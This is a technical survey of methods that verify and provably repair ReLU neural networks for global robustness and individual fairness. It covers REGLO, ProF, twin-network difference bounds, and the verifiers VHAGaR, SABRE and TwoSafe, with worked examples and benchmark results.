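# Provable repair of neural networks for global robustness and individual fairness

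## Global robustness, individual fairness and what it means to repair a network

Ordinary training does not prevent a neural network from giving very different outputs for two almost identical inputs. An image classifier can switch labels after a change that no person would notice. Two loan applicants with the same income and the same record can get opposite answers because one of them is older. *Provable repair* changes some of a trained network's weights and proves that no such pair of inputs remains in a stated part of the input space. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for whole regions of inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ProF, which does it for inputs close to those of chosen people.

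Global robustness and individual fairness both need an exact definition of a fault. This is hard to get right because the most obvious definition rules out every useful classifier.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

The networks here are feed-forward, meaning that values pass through a fixed sequence of layers with no loops. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A unit is *active* on an input when its sum, including the bias, is positive, and inactive otherwise. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values without applying a ReLU. The weights in this sum are the last-layer weights θ.

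Ma and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), f = 1 − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂.

An output of zero or more means "yes" and a negative output means "no". A raw score like this, before conversion into a probability, is called a *logit*.

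When x₂ is close to zero, both units are active, the x₂ terms cancel, and f = 1 − 0.2x₁. When 6x₂ exceeds x₁, the second unit is inactive and f = 1 − 0.1x₁ − 0.6x₂. The third case mirrors the second, with x₂ negative. So the network consists of three flat pieces joined along the lines x₁ = 6x₂ and x₁ = −6x₂. Each piece is a *linear region*, a set of inputs on which the same units are active, so that the network is a single linear function.

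Larger networks work the same way, with many more pieces. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. Each pattern that occurs defines a region of inputs where the gradient (how fast the output changes as each input changes) is constant. The borders between regions depend only on the sums inside the hidden units, so changing θ tilts the pieces without moving their borders.

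### From one input to a whole region

The older and more common requirement is *local robustness*. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if every input within some distance δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out two drawbacks. First, the guarantee covers only the points that someone has checked, out of infinitely many. Second, the right δ varies from point to point, because an input deep inside a class should keep its label under a large change, while a tiny δ may be acceptable for an input near the border between two classes.

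Their alternative leaves both inputs free and limits the difference between the two outputs. Fu and colleagues put it in a general form, *global robustness*, written P(X, Ω, ε):

for every x in X and every Δx in Ω, ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Here X is the input region, Ω is the perturbation set (the input changes under consideration) and ε is the tolerance, the largest output change permitted. For a single output, the double bars mean absolute value. The changed input x + Δx must also be in the domain of f. If Ω contains every change of length at most δ, the result is the usual robustness to small disturbances.

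"Global" means over all of X, and X can be narrow. In one traffic-sign experiment, Fu and colleagues defined X as a box that spans, for each pixel, the 30th to the 70th percentile of values in one class's training images. At any single pixel, about 60% of those images fall outside this range, so at least that share fall outside the box. A proof over X covers infinitely many inputs but may cover few of the images a camera would record.

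Global robustness is a *relational property*, a requirement on the outputs for two inputs taken together. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) contrasts this with local robustness, where the label of x₀ is known in advance, so one run of the network on a nearby input is enough to expose a violation. A counterexample to global robustness must be a pair of inputs, because neither input is a reference point. This makes global robustness harder to check. In 2017, the tool that Katz and colleagues built could verify local robustness for networks of several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen.

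### Individual fairness as a special case

The fairness requirement has a separate origin in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), where Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. They had in mind cases like a credit card company using a tracking network's data on website visitors to decide which cards to show them. They thought equal approval rates across groups were not enough, because a system can achieve them and still treat particular people in a plainly unfair way.

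To make this precise they assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, specific to the task, and a classifier M that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. With D as a distance between distributions, fairness is the condition

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

What counts as fair therefore depends on the similarity metric d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they consider justifying any particular d one of the hardest parts of their framework.

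Work on neural networks mostly uses a version of individual fairness with two thresholds. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) requires that any two people whose distance is below the first threshold get outputs that differ by no more than the second. One of the paper's distances gives zero weight to sensitive features such as race or sex, so two people who differ only in those features are at distance zero. Dwork's inequality would require identical treatment for them, while the two-threshold version allows their outputs to differ slightly, up to the second threshold.

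That slack is ε, and individual fairness becomes a case of global robustness. Some features are protected, such as age. Let Ω contain exactly the changes that leave all the other features fixed. The network is *individually fair* on X, with tolerance ε, if P(X, Ω, ε) holds for this Ω. The REGLO paper uses "sensitive" for the features its formula holds fixed, so its credit experiment labels every feature except age "sensitive". The experiment tests the property defined here, in which only age may change.

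A relaxed form also lets the other features differ slightly, because a trivial difference in income should not justify a different answer. In the small network above, let x₁ be the protected feature and let x₂ differ by up to 1. The applicant (4, 0) scores 0.2 and gets a yes, while (8, 1) scores −0.6 and gets a no. Ma and colleagues call such a pair discriminatory. Here, changing the protected feature alone is enough to change the answer, since (8, 0) also scores −0.6.

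This is a weak notion of fairness. Boetius and Leue remark that a network trivially meets the strict form if it never receives the protected feature, and that this is known to be insufficient for fairness in the real world. Other features can carry the same information, as a postcode can stand in for race. Dwork's framework can account for this through the choice of d, but not in the special case that gives protected features zero weight. The owner of a finished network could also get strict fairness without repair by entering the same age for everybody. A repair for the strict form is therefore worthwhile only if it loses less accuracy than this crude baseline or also covers the relaxed form, where a fixed age is not enough.

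### Why the label cannot stay fixed everywhere

The definition needs ε because no classifier with more than one label can meet the simpler requirement that the label never change under a small disturbance, over a whole space of real-valued inputs. On a straight line between two inputs from different classes, the label must change somewhere, and inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together yet have different labels. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this argument to prove that every such classifier fails the same-label version of global robustness, however small δ is.

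In an example with a single feature, a linear classifier fitted to five training points classifies all five correctly, with its boundary at about 0.6946. The training point nearest the boundary is 0.7, so tests at the training points pass for any δ below 0.0054, even though the inputs 0.6945 and 0.6947 get different labels.

Strict individual fairness is an exception because the proof needs a chain of small permitted changes from one class to the other. If only age may change, no chain leads from a poor applicant to a rich one. A network that scores on income alone never changes its answer when age changes, yet it still approves some people and refuses others. The relaxed form can allow such chains. If income can vary continuously and every small change in it is permitted, requiring the label to stay the same under all these changes again forces a single label on everyone. Ma and colleagues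 require the same label under the relaxed form only around a finite list of people, which is attainable.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile. They also object to the version with a tolerance, because two scores can be close while the labels differ. The objection is correct, but I think the conclusion is too strong, since a bound on the output still limits where a label can flip.

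Suppose P(X, Ω, ε) holds for a network with one logit. If f(x) > ε, then f(x + Δx) ≥ f(x) − ε > 0, so the answer is still yes. If f(x) < −ε, the answer stays no by the same reasoning. The answer can therefore change only where |f(x)| ≤ ε. In the earlier example, the scores 0.2 and −0.6 differ by 0.8, so the property forbids the pair at a tolerance of 0.5. At a tolerance of 1 it would allow the pair, even though one applicant is approved and the other refused.

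How much this guarantees depends on how large the network's outputs are. Dividing the last-layer weights and the output bias by ten shrinks every output difference tenfold but leaves every label unchanged. The two applicants now score 0.02 and −0.06, which passes a tolerance of 0.1, although neither applicant's outcome has improved. More people now fall inside the band of scores where labels can flip. A value of ε therefore needs to be reported with either the usual size of the scores or the share of real inputs that fall inside the band.

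### Exempting uncertain predictions

The other solution is to keep the same-label requirement but exempt inputs near the decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, which marks an input as not locally robust. Two nearby inputs may then have different outputs if one of those outputs is ⊥.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. With two classes and a logit f, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|f|)), which is 50% at the decision boundary and rises with |f|. If the network's confidence on x is above a threshold τ, the property requires every input close to x to get the same label. This version is *asymmetric* because the network has to be confident on only one of the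 two inputs.

Two years later, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, judged that too strict. A network might label a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, then label it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. If the system hands every prediction below 80% confidence to a person, the second label does no harm. Their *symmetric* version therefore counts a violation only when both predictions are confident and the labels differ.

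With a confidence threshold of 75% and inputs that can move by up to 1.5, a one-input network with logit f(x) = x satisfies the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one. Its confidence reaches 75% when x is at least ln 3, about 1.10, from zero. Confident inputs with opposite labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, which is too far for the symmetric property to be violated. The asymmetric property fails because the confident input 1.1 can move to −0.4, where the label is different.

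For a single logit, a bound on the output implies both versions. The argument above gives the asymmetric property at τ = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). If the label flips, the two scores lie on opposite sides of zero, so their absolute values add up to the gap between them, which is at most ε. The absolute values therefore cannot both exceed ε/2, which gives the symmetric property at τ = 1/(1 + e^(−ε/2)). With ε = 0.5, the thresholds are about 62% and 56%. Neither version implies the output bound, because a score that rises from 3 to 30 breaks the bound without changing the label. That rise would matter to a lender who sets interest rates by the score, but not to one who only approves or refuses loans.

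A confidence threshold can also exempt many predictions from the fairness guarantee. Athavale and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate the chance of reoffending. With ethnicity as the protected feature, they still found counterexamples at a threshold of 99%. They could prove the network fair only for predictions above 99.9%, which for a single logit means a score beyond 6.9. The proof is valid, but it is probably not useful for most defendants.

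### The repair problem

Fu and colleagues define repairing a network f that violates P(X, Ω, ε) as finding a network f̂ that satisfies it and has the same number of layers and units. ProF solves a narrower problem. The user supplies a finite list of people, and the repaired network must give the same answer throughout each person's neighbourhood, which contains everyone who differs from that person only in the permitted ways. Ma and colleagues hope for an improvement elsewhere and measure it, but their proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the people on the list.

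Neither definition requires accuracy. Dwork and colleagues observe that a classifier that treats everyone identically always satisfies their fairness condition. Similarly, a network with θ set to zero is globally robust because its output is constant. A repair method therefore needs some way to keep the network close to the original. REGLO looks for the smallest sufficient change to θ, and ProF uses a small sample of training data to maintain performance.

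Repair, in the sense used here, writes the requirement as constraints on the network's weights and solves for weights that meet them. *Verification* tries to prove that a network has the required property, or finds a counterexample, without changing the network. Repair methods use it as a component. *Fine-tuning* trains the network further on violations that have already been found, while adversarial training uses inputs perturbed by an attack from the start. Both add a penalty for violations to the loss that training minimises, but, as Fu and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that training drives the penalty to zero. Some training methods do build in a guarantee, but they need control of the training.

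The reasons for repairing a network instead of training a new one are mostly practical. The network may come from a third party that doesn't share its training data, or the data may be private. Training may be expensive, or the fault may be discovered only after the network is in use, when its owner wants to change as little as possible. These reasons don't apply equally to every method. REGLO does not require the original training data, while Ma and colleagues assume that the repairer has a small part of it. Someone who has all the data and can afford to retrain has much less reason to prefer repair.

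A *sound* repair method never certifies a network that violates the property, but it may fail to certify one that satisfies it, as methods that rely on approximate bounds often do. A *complete* method always finds a repair if one exists. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) proves soundness and completeness for an earlier method that corrects wrong outputs on single inputs by attaching small patch networks. Fu and colleagues claim both for REGLO on piecewise linear networks, which include ReLU networks.

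Completeness is easier to achieve than soundness, because a constant network is always available as a repair. Fu and colleagues use "soundness" for two different guarantees, either that the repaired network satisfies the given property or that the violations the method found are gone. A method that samples some faulty regions and fixes those can be sound in the second sense while faults remain in regions it did not sample.

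## Bounding how far the outputs for two similar inputs can differ

A repair that limits a network's largest output change to ε must start with a *difference bound*, a proved upper limit on how much the outputs for any two similar inputs in a region can differ. Testing many pairs gives only a lower limit on the largest difference, because an untested pair may be worse. If the difference bound is at most ε, the network meets the requirement. If it is larger, either the network violates the requirement or the bound is loose. A loose bound can force a repair to change the weights more than necessary.

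A small credit-scoring network shows the calculation. Its inputs are income u and a protected feature s, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(u + s − 1), h₂ = ReLU(u), f = 2h₁ + h₂.

Only s may change, and the tolerance ε is 0.5. The worst pair is easy to find by hand. At u = 1 the first unit h₁ equals s, so moving s from 0 to 1 raises the score from 1 to 3, a change of four times the tolerance. No pair differs by more, because h₂ does not depend on s and h₁ always lies between 0 and 1. In a larger network nobody can find the worst pair by hand, so the bound has to come from a general method.

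### Two copies of one network

The standard construction is a *twin network*, made of two copies of the network with the same weights. One copy receives x, the other receives x + Δx, and a final step subtracts one output from the other. As Fu and colleagues explain, this turns a question about pairs of inputs into a question about single inputs to a larger network, which existing verifiers for local robustness can handle. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues used this construction with Marabou, a general-purpose verifier for neural networks. They call it *self-composition*, a term from software verification.

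The twin of the credit network has four hidden units and three inputs, u, s and s′, because both copies share the same income. Doubling the units squares the maximum number of patterns of active and inactive units, so exact methods need much more computation.

Approximate bounds take much less computation. The simplest kind is an interval, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. In the credit network, u + s − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1]. The same range holds for h₂, so f lies in [0, 3]. The second copy's output has the same range, so the difference between the two outputs lies in [−3, 3]. This gives a difference bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2.

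The bound is too loose because computing a separate interval for each copy ignores the fact that both have the same income. For a difference of 3, one copy would have to score 3, which requires u = 1, while the other scored 0, which requires u = 0. If s may change by only 0.1, the largest true difference falls to 0.2, but the bound stays at 3 because neither interval depends on the size of the change.

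More precise bounds on each copy do not solve this. Athavale and colleagues (2026) give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). They feed both copies the same input, so every true difference is zero. The input to the second ReLU can be positive or negative, so their approximation adds an error term for that unit in each copy. These error terms are independent, so after subtraction the unit's values in the two copies could apparently differ by as much as 1.

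### Carrying the difference through the layers

The remedy is to bound the difference itself, layer by layer, alongside the two copies. For each hidden unit, let p be its weighted sum in the first copy and p + Δp the sum in the second. Let Δh be the difference between the two values after the ReLU.

In the linear step, p = w·y + b, where y holds the previous layer's values. Subtracting one input's p from the other's cancels the bias, so Δp = w·Δy exactly.

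The ReLU step is harder, because Δh depends on p as well as on Δp. If both sums are negative, Δh is zero. If both are positive, Δh equals Δp. In the remaining cases Δh lies somewhere between zero and Δp. So without any knowledge of p,

0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δp when Δp ≥ 0, and Δp ≤ Δh ≤ 0 when Δp ≤ 0.

On a graph with Δp along the horizontal axis and Δh along the vertical one, these inequalities describe two triangles that touch at the origin. Linear optimization needs a region without such a pinch in the middle, so the usual relaxation encloses both triangles between two straight lines. If Δp lies between a and b, with a < 0 < b, the lines are

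a(b − Δp)/(b − a) ≤ Δh ≤ b(Δp − a)/(b − a).

In the credit network, income does not change, so Δh₂ = 0. The sum in the first unit changes by exactly Δs, which lies in [−1, 1]. With a = −1 and b = 1, the formula becomes

(Δs − 1)/2 ≤ Δh₁ ≤ (Δs + 1)/2,

which puts Δh₁ in [−1, 1]. The output difference 2Δh₁ + Δh₂ therefore lies in [−2, 2], and the bound of 2 is exact. If s may move by only 0.1, the same steps give 0.2, which is also exact.

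The relaxation has some slack. At Δs = 0 it allows Δh₁ to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although two identical inputs must give identical outputs. This doesn't loosen the bound for the credit network, because the worst case is at the ends of the range of Δs. In a deeper network, the slack passes into the next layer and can grow.

### Linear formulas instead of intervals

REGLO gets its difference bounds from ITNE (interleaving twin-network encoding), which Wang, Huang and Zhu introduced in 2022. ITNE links matching units in the two copies throughout the network, instead of relating the copies only at the input and the output. For each *repair region*, a part of the input space on which the repair enforces the property, it produces linear bounds on the differences Δz in the last hidden layer:

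Dˡ·Δx + eˡ ≤ Δz ≤ Dᵘ·Δx + eᵘ.

ITNE computes the matrices D and vectors e for that region. In the credit network, the bounds (Δs ± 1)/2 on Δh₁ have this form. Fu and colleagues then find the maximum of ‖θ·Δz‖ over every Δx in Ω and every Δz within these bounds. For θ = (2, 1), this maximum is 2.

Stopping at the last hidden layer suits a repair that changes only θ, because the bounds on Δz depend only on the hidden layers and so remain valid for any new last-layer weights.

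Keeping Δx in the formulas also preserves connections between units that intervals would lose. For example, the two-unit network of Ma and colleagues has hidden sums x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, and both units have weight −0.1 in the output. If only x₂ may change, by up to 0.1, the sums change by 6Δx₂ and −6Δx₂, each between −0.6 and 0.6. With intervals, both units could rise by 0.6 at once, which would change f by 0.12. The linear bounds are Δh₁ ≤ 3Δx₂ + 0.3 and Δh₂ ≤ −3Δx₂ + 0.3. Adding them cancels Δx₂, so the total rise is at most 0.6, and the lower bounds limit the fall in the same way. Therefore f changes by at most 0.06, and the pair (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.6) reaches that value.

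RaVeN, a 2024 tool by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, uses the same relaxation and adds what is known about each copy. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules case by case. If a unit is certainly inactive in both copies, Δh is zero. If it is certainly active in both, Δh equals Δp. If it is certainly active in one and inactive in the other, Δh is plus or minus the unit's value in the active copy. RaVeN needs an approximation only when the sign of the unit's sum is undecided in at least one copy. Separate bounds on each copy are therefore still useful alongside bounds on the difference.

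Methods of this kind are sound but not complete. A complete verifier always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. An approximate method may report a pair of inputs that does not violate the property. Running the network on that pair reveals the false alarm but does not show whether the property holds.

### Exact bounds from a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU without error. For the first unit of the credit network, with p = u + s − 1 in [−1, 1], a variable t that must be 0 or 1 goes into four constraints:

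h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ t, h ≤ p + 1 − t.

Setting t = 1 forces h = p, and setting t = 0 forces h = 0. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these 0/1 variables, and a twin network has twice as many as the original network.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) introduces VHAGaR, a verifier that makes such programs practical for some image classifiers. It adds constraints that follow from the permitted change. For example, if the change blackens one pixel, a unit that does not depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so both can share one 0/1 variable. Similarly, in the credit network, if s′ is the larger of the two values, h₁ can never be active for s and inactive for s′, so the solver can skip that case.

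VHAGaR also runs an attack before the main search. It adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for bad inputs by repeatedly following the network's gradient. The attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs and searches for ones that the network classifies confidently but whose labels a permitted change can flip. The most confident one it finds gives the solver a lower limit, so the solver can skip less confident inputs. The two additions together made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster than the plain MILP.

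VHAGaR computes the smallest confidence at which no permitted change can alter the label, rather than a bound on output differences. It measures confidence by the *lead*, the gap between the score of the chosen class and the next highest score. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen chose this because a bound on output differences does not directly show that a classifier keeps its label. REGLO needs such a bound, and in principle VHAGaR's constraints could supply an exact one if the solver maximised the output difference instead.

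The solver can stop at any time with a lower and an upper bound on the answer. Given enough time, the two bounds meet, so VHAGaR is complete up to numerical precision. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen allowed it three hours for each pair of classes, on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. The results below are averages for classifiers of handwritten digits, as percentages of the largest lead the network can produce on any input. Every pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

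| Neurons | Lead needed for a stable label | Time | Largest lead on a real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57–58% | 3.9 minutes | 73% |
| 550 | 23–44% | 3 hours (limit) | 30% |
| 2,077 | 25% | 4.9 minutes | 42% |

The largest network took about five minutes, but the limits for one about a quarter its size were still far apart after three hours, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. Across all the experiments, the gap between VHAGaR's two limits averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which was also 130.6 times slower. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not compare VHAGaR with ITNE because ITNE's code was not available at the time.

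Testing the 2,077-neuron network on 70,000 images gave an overly optimistic estimate of 12% for the required lead, less than half the true figure.

The proofs must hold for every possible image, including meaningless noise, so the required lead is very high. For the largest network, 25% corresponds to a lead of about 37 in the raw scores, at which the probability of the chosen class is practically 100%. Some real images reach this lead. For the 550-neuron network, the proof holds only above 44%, while even the real images that the network classifies most confidently average 30%. The proof therefore probably applies to few real images, or none.

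### Splitting on the sign of the difference

*Branch and bound* is a compromise between quick approximations and exact programs. When a relaxed bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, computes a tighter bound for each and repeats. Usually, one case assumes that a particular unit in one copy of the network is active, and the other assumes that it is inactive.

SABRE, a tool built by Fukuda and colleagues, instead splits on the difference between paired units, with one case for Δp ≤ 0 and another for Δp ≥ 0. Each case contains only one of the two triangles, which needs no further relaxation. In the credit network, the case Δs ≥ 0 gives 0 ≤ Δh₁ ≤ Δs, so the bounds now correctly give identical outputs for identical inputs.

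SABRE is still incomplete because Δh can lie anywhere between zero and Δp inside a triangle, and knowing the sign of Δp cannot narrow that range further. Splitting a ReLU into active and inactive cases makes it linear in each case, so enough of those splits lead to an exact answer. Fukuda and colleagues accept incompleteness because their splits usually tighten the bound faster.

The order in which SABRE splits units strongly affects how many problems it solves. It estimates how much each possible split would improve the output bound, using quantities it has already computed for the linear program. With this rule it solved 204 problems that RaVeN could not, compared with 116 when it chose units at random.

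Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. ACAS Xu is a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and the other networks classify digits, objects or traffic signs. SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails, so the last two columns count the problems solved after RaVeN failed. The last column gives the better of two methods that split single units.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single units |
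|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Objects (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. The other 498 have neither a proof nor a counterexample. On ACAS Xu, RaVeN took about 3 seconds for each problem it solved, while SABRE took about 86 seconds for each additional problem it solved. On the convolutional digit network, SABRE averaged over six minutes, with a ten-minute limit.

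SABRE did worse than single-unit splitting on CIFAR, mainly when the two images could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel, where it solved 5 problems and the single-unit methods solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the single-unit methods solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input changes produce narrow ranges for Δp, so splitting those ranges gains little. The CIFAR network also has many more units with undecided signs than the other image networks.

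The number of input dimensions that can vary also matters. In a test on 45 problems, SABRE solved 41 when an eighth of the dimensions could vary and 24 when all could. The average number of undecided units rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068. This looks encouraging for individual fairness, where only a few features differ between the two inputs, but the benefit may be smaller there because the other features still range over the whole region X, which leaves many signs undecided.

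The region X is also small in the image problems. Every pixel in both images must be within 12/256 of its value in one chosen image. The result for 9,518 neurons is therefore closer to local robustness than to a guarantee for all images. The ACAS Xu problems cover much wider ranges, taken from the operating conditions in the original benchmark.

### Shared terms for the two copies

TwoSafe, a 2026 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, tracks differences with *zonotopes*. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of terms that vary independently between −1 and 1. Two values that contain the same term stay linked through later calculations.

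The difficulty is how to write the two inputs at the start. Suppose an input lies in [0, 1] and may change by up to 0.1. If both copies use the same formula, their difference is always zero and the proof ignores every pair that matters. If they use unrelated formulas, the link between them disappears. TwoSafe uses one large shared term and two small separate ones:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂, x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

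The shared term e₁ sets the rough position of both inputs, and the small terms move each separately. Each input can take any value in [0, 1], but their difference, 0.05(e₂ − e₃), never exceeds 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that this form covers exactly the permitted pairs.

TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network, one for each of the network's two copies and one for the difference between them. At the output, it uses linear programs to check whether the two copies could confidently choose different classes. If the answer is unclear, it halves the range of one of the terms and tries again. Halving the input range would be unsound, because it would drop pairs that lie on opposite sides of the cut. After two hours TwoSafe stops and returns "unknown", so it is sound but not complete.

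TwoSafe's widest test network has 500 ReLUs and recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor readings. The input region covers each reading's entire normalised range, from −1 to 1. With changes of up to 0.001, TwoSafe proved in 1.4 seconds that any prediction above 60% confidence keeps its label. With changes of up to 0.01, it could prove this only for predictions above 99% confidence. The symmetric property, which counts a violation only if both predictions are confident, held above 90% confidence, but TwoSafe found a real counterexample at 60%.

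The deepest network, from ACAS Xu, has six layers of 50 ReLUs. For changes of up to 0.001, a proof at 99% confidence took 182 seconds and one at 70% took 6,742 seconds. These proofs apply to a smaller box of inputs, and Athavale and colleagues found no input in that box that reaches the required confidence. If no such input exists, the property is trivially true, so the proof guarantees nothing.

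Network size again did not reliably predict difficulty. TwoSafe timed out at 80% confidence on a particle-physics network with only 80 ReLUs, although it had handled the 500-ReLU network at 60%. The larger network had an advantage because it was trained with L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero. Athavale and colleagues note that L1 regularisation also helps with other verification problems.

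The main comparison is with their own 2024 verifier, which they had tested on networks of up to 15 ReLUs. That verifier replaces the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with an approximation whose error grows with the number of classes and reaches 0.40 for five classes. It reported false counterexamples or ran out of time on the particle-physics network, and ran out of memory on the 500-ReLU network.

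Like VHAGaR, TwoSafe proves that two similar inputs get the same label, but it does not prove that their scores stay close. Its third zonotope bounds the output difference, so the method could in principle provide what REGLO needs. However, the tests do not measure how tight that bound is.

### How large a network global methods can handle

Athavale and colleagues estimate that local verifiers handle networks with thousands of neurons, while global verifiers before TwoSafe handled tens at most. The estimate for global verifiers is too low for label-based properties, since VHAGaR had already found an exact answer for a network with 2,077 neurons over all possible images. They do not compare TwoSafe with VHAGaR, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the two tools prove different properties over regions of very different sizes.

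| Tool | What it proves | Largest test network | Inputs covered there | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues' 2024 verifier | Same label at high confidence | 15 ReLUs | Whole input range | No |
| VHAGaR (2024) | Same label above a minimum lead | 2,077 neurons | All possible images | Yes, given enough time |
| SABRE (2026) | Bounded output difference | 9,518 neurons | Small box around one image | No |
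| TwoSafe (2026) | Same label at high confidence | 500 ReLUs | Whole input range | No |

SABRE is the only one of the four that proves the property REGLO enforces. The evidence for that property over wide input ranges comes from ACAS Xu networks of about 300 neurons, where RaVeN and SABRE together settled 109 of 230 problems. REGLO's task is easier in one respect, because it needs difference bounds only for its repair regions, and Fu and colleagues expect only a small share of linear regions to violate the property.

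## Finding the input regions where the property fails

REGLO therefore begins by finding the regions that cause the violations. It searches for single points where the output changes steeply, because Fu and colleagues prove that such a point lies between any two inputs that violate the property. This takes less computation than searching for violating pairs, since each pair combines two points from a space that may have hundreds of dimensions. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant on each linear region, so checking one point gives the gradient of the whole region.

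### A steep point between the two inputs

The theorem compares the gradient with the size of the perturbation set. The diameter of Ω, written dia(Ω), is the largest distance between any two changes in it. If Δx is in Ω and ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ > ε, then some point x′ between x and x + Δx satisfies

‖∂f/∂x(x′)‖ > ε/dia(Ω).

For a single output, the left side is the length of the gradient. For several outputs, it is the largest output change per unit of input change in any direction.

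The proof uses the mean value inequality, which limits a function's change over any stretch where it is differentiable to at most the length of the stretch times the highest rate of change on it. A ReLU network is generally not differentiable at the borders between linear regions, so Fu and colleagues apply the inequality to one piece of the path at a time.

Two applicants to the credit network both have income u = 0.6, but one has s = 0 and the other has s = 1. They score 0.6 and 1.8, a difference of 1.2, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.5. The path from the first applicant to the second crosses a border at s = 0.4, where h₁ becomes active. The score stays constant on the first piece, which is 40% of the path, and rises by 1.2 on the remaining 60%. If the score had changed by at most 0.2 on the first piece and 0.3 on the second, their proportional shares of the tolerance, the total change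 could not have exceeded 0.5. The change on the second piece exceeds its share, and the average slope there is 1.2/0.6 = 2, so the gradient must reach at least 2 somewhere on that piece.

The general argument is the same. Let t run from 0 to 1 as the input moves from x to x + Δx, and let ℓᵢ be the length of piece i, so that the lengths add up to 1. If the output changed by at most ℓᵢε on every piece, the total change would be at most ε. A violating pair therefore has a piece on which the output changes by more than ℓᵢε. By the mean value inequality, the rate of change in t exceeds ε at some point x′ of that piece. This rate is ‖∂f/∂x(x′)·Δx‖, which is at most ‖∂f/∂x(x′)‖·‖Δx‖, so

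‖∂f/∂x(x′)‖ > ε/‖Δx‖.

The printed theorem follows because ‖Δx‖ is at most dia(Ω), as long as Ω includes the option of no change.

The argument has a small gap when the whole path runs along a border, since f may then have no gradient anywhere on the path. Fu and colleagues reply that the borders have zero volume, but this does not close the gap because a single path also has zero volume. The gap is easy to close for a ReLU network because its output is continuous, so shifting both inputs slightly sideways moves the path off the border and preserves the violation.

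The claim that the theorem also covers the Heaviside activation function is wrong, because the theorem requires a continuous network. The Heaviside function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its output changes by 1 even though its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists.

The steep point can also lie where there are no real inputs. If a network codes sex as 0 or 1, its output may be steep only around 0.5. If X contains applicants up to the age of 24 and Ω allows any change of age, the path from one of them to a 60-year-old leaves X. A search meant to find every failure has to cover these intermediate points.

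### How steep is steep enough

In the credit network, s stays between 0 and 1, so a change in s lies between −1 and 1. The diameter of Ω is 2, and the printed threshold is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The search flags only the region where u + s exceeds 1, because the gradient in s is 2 there and 0 elsewhere.

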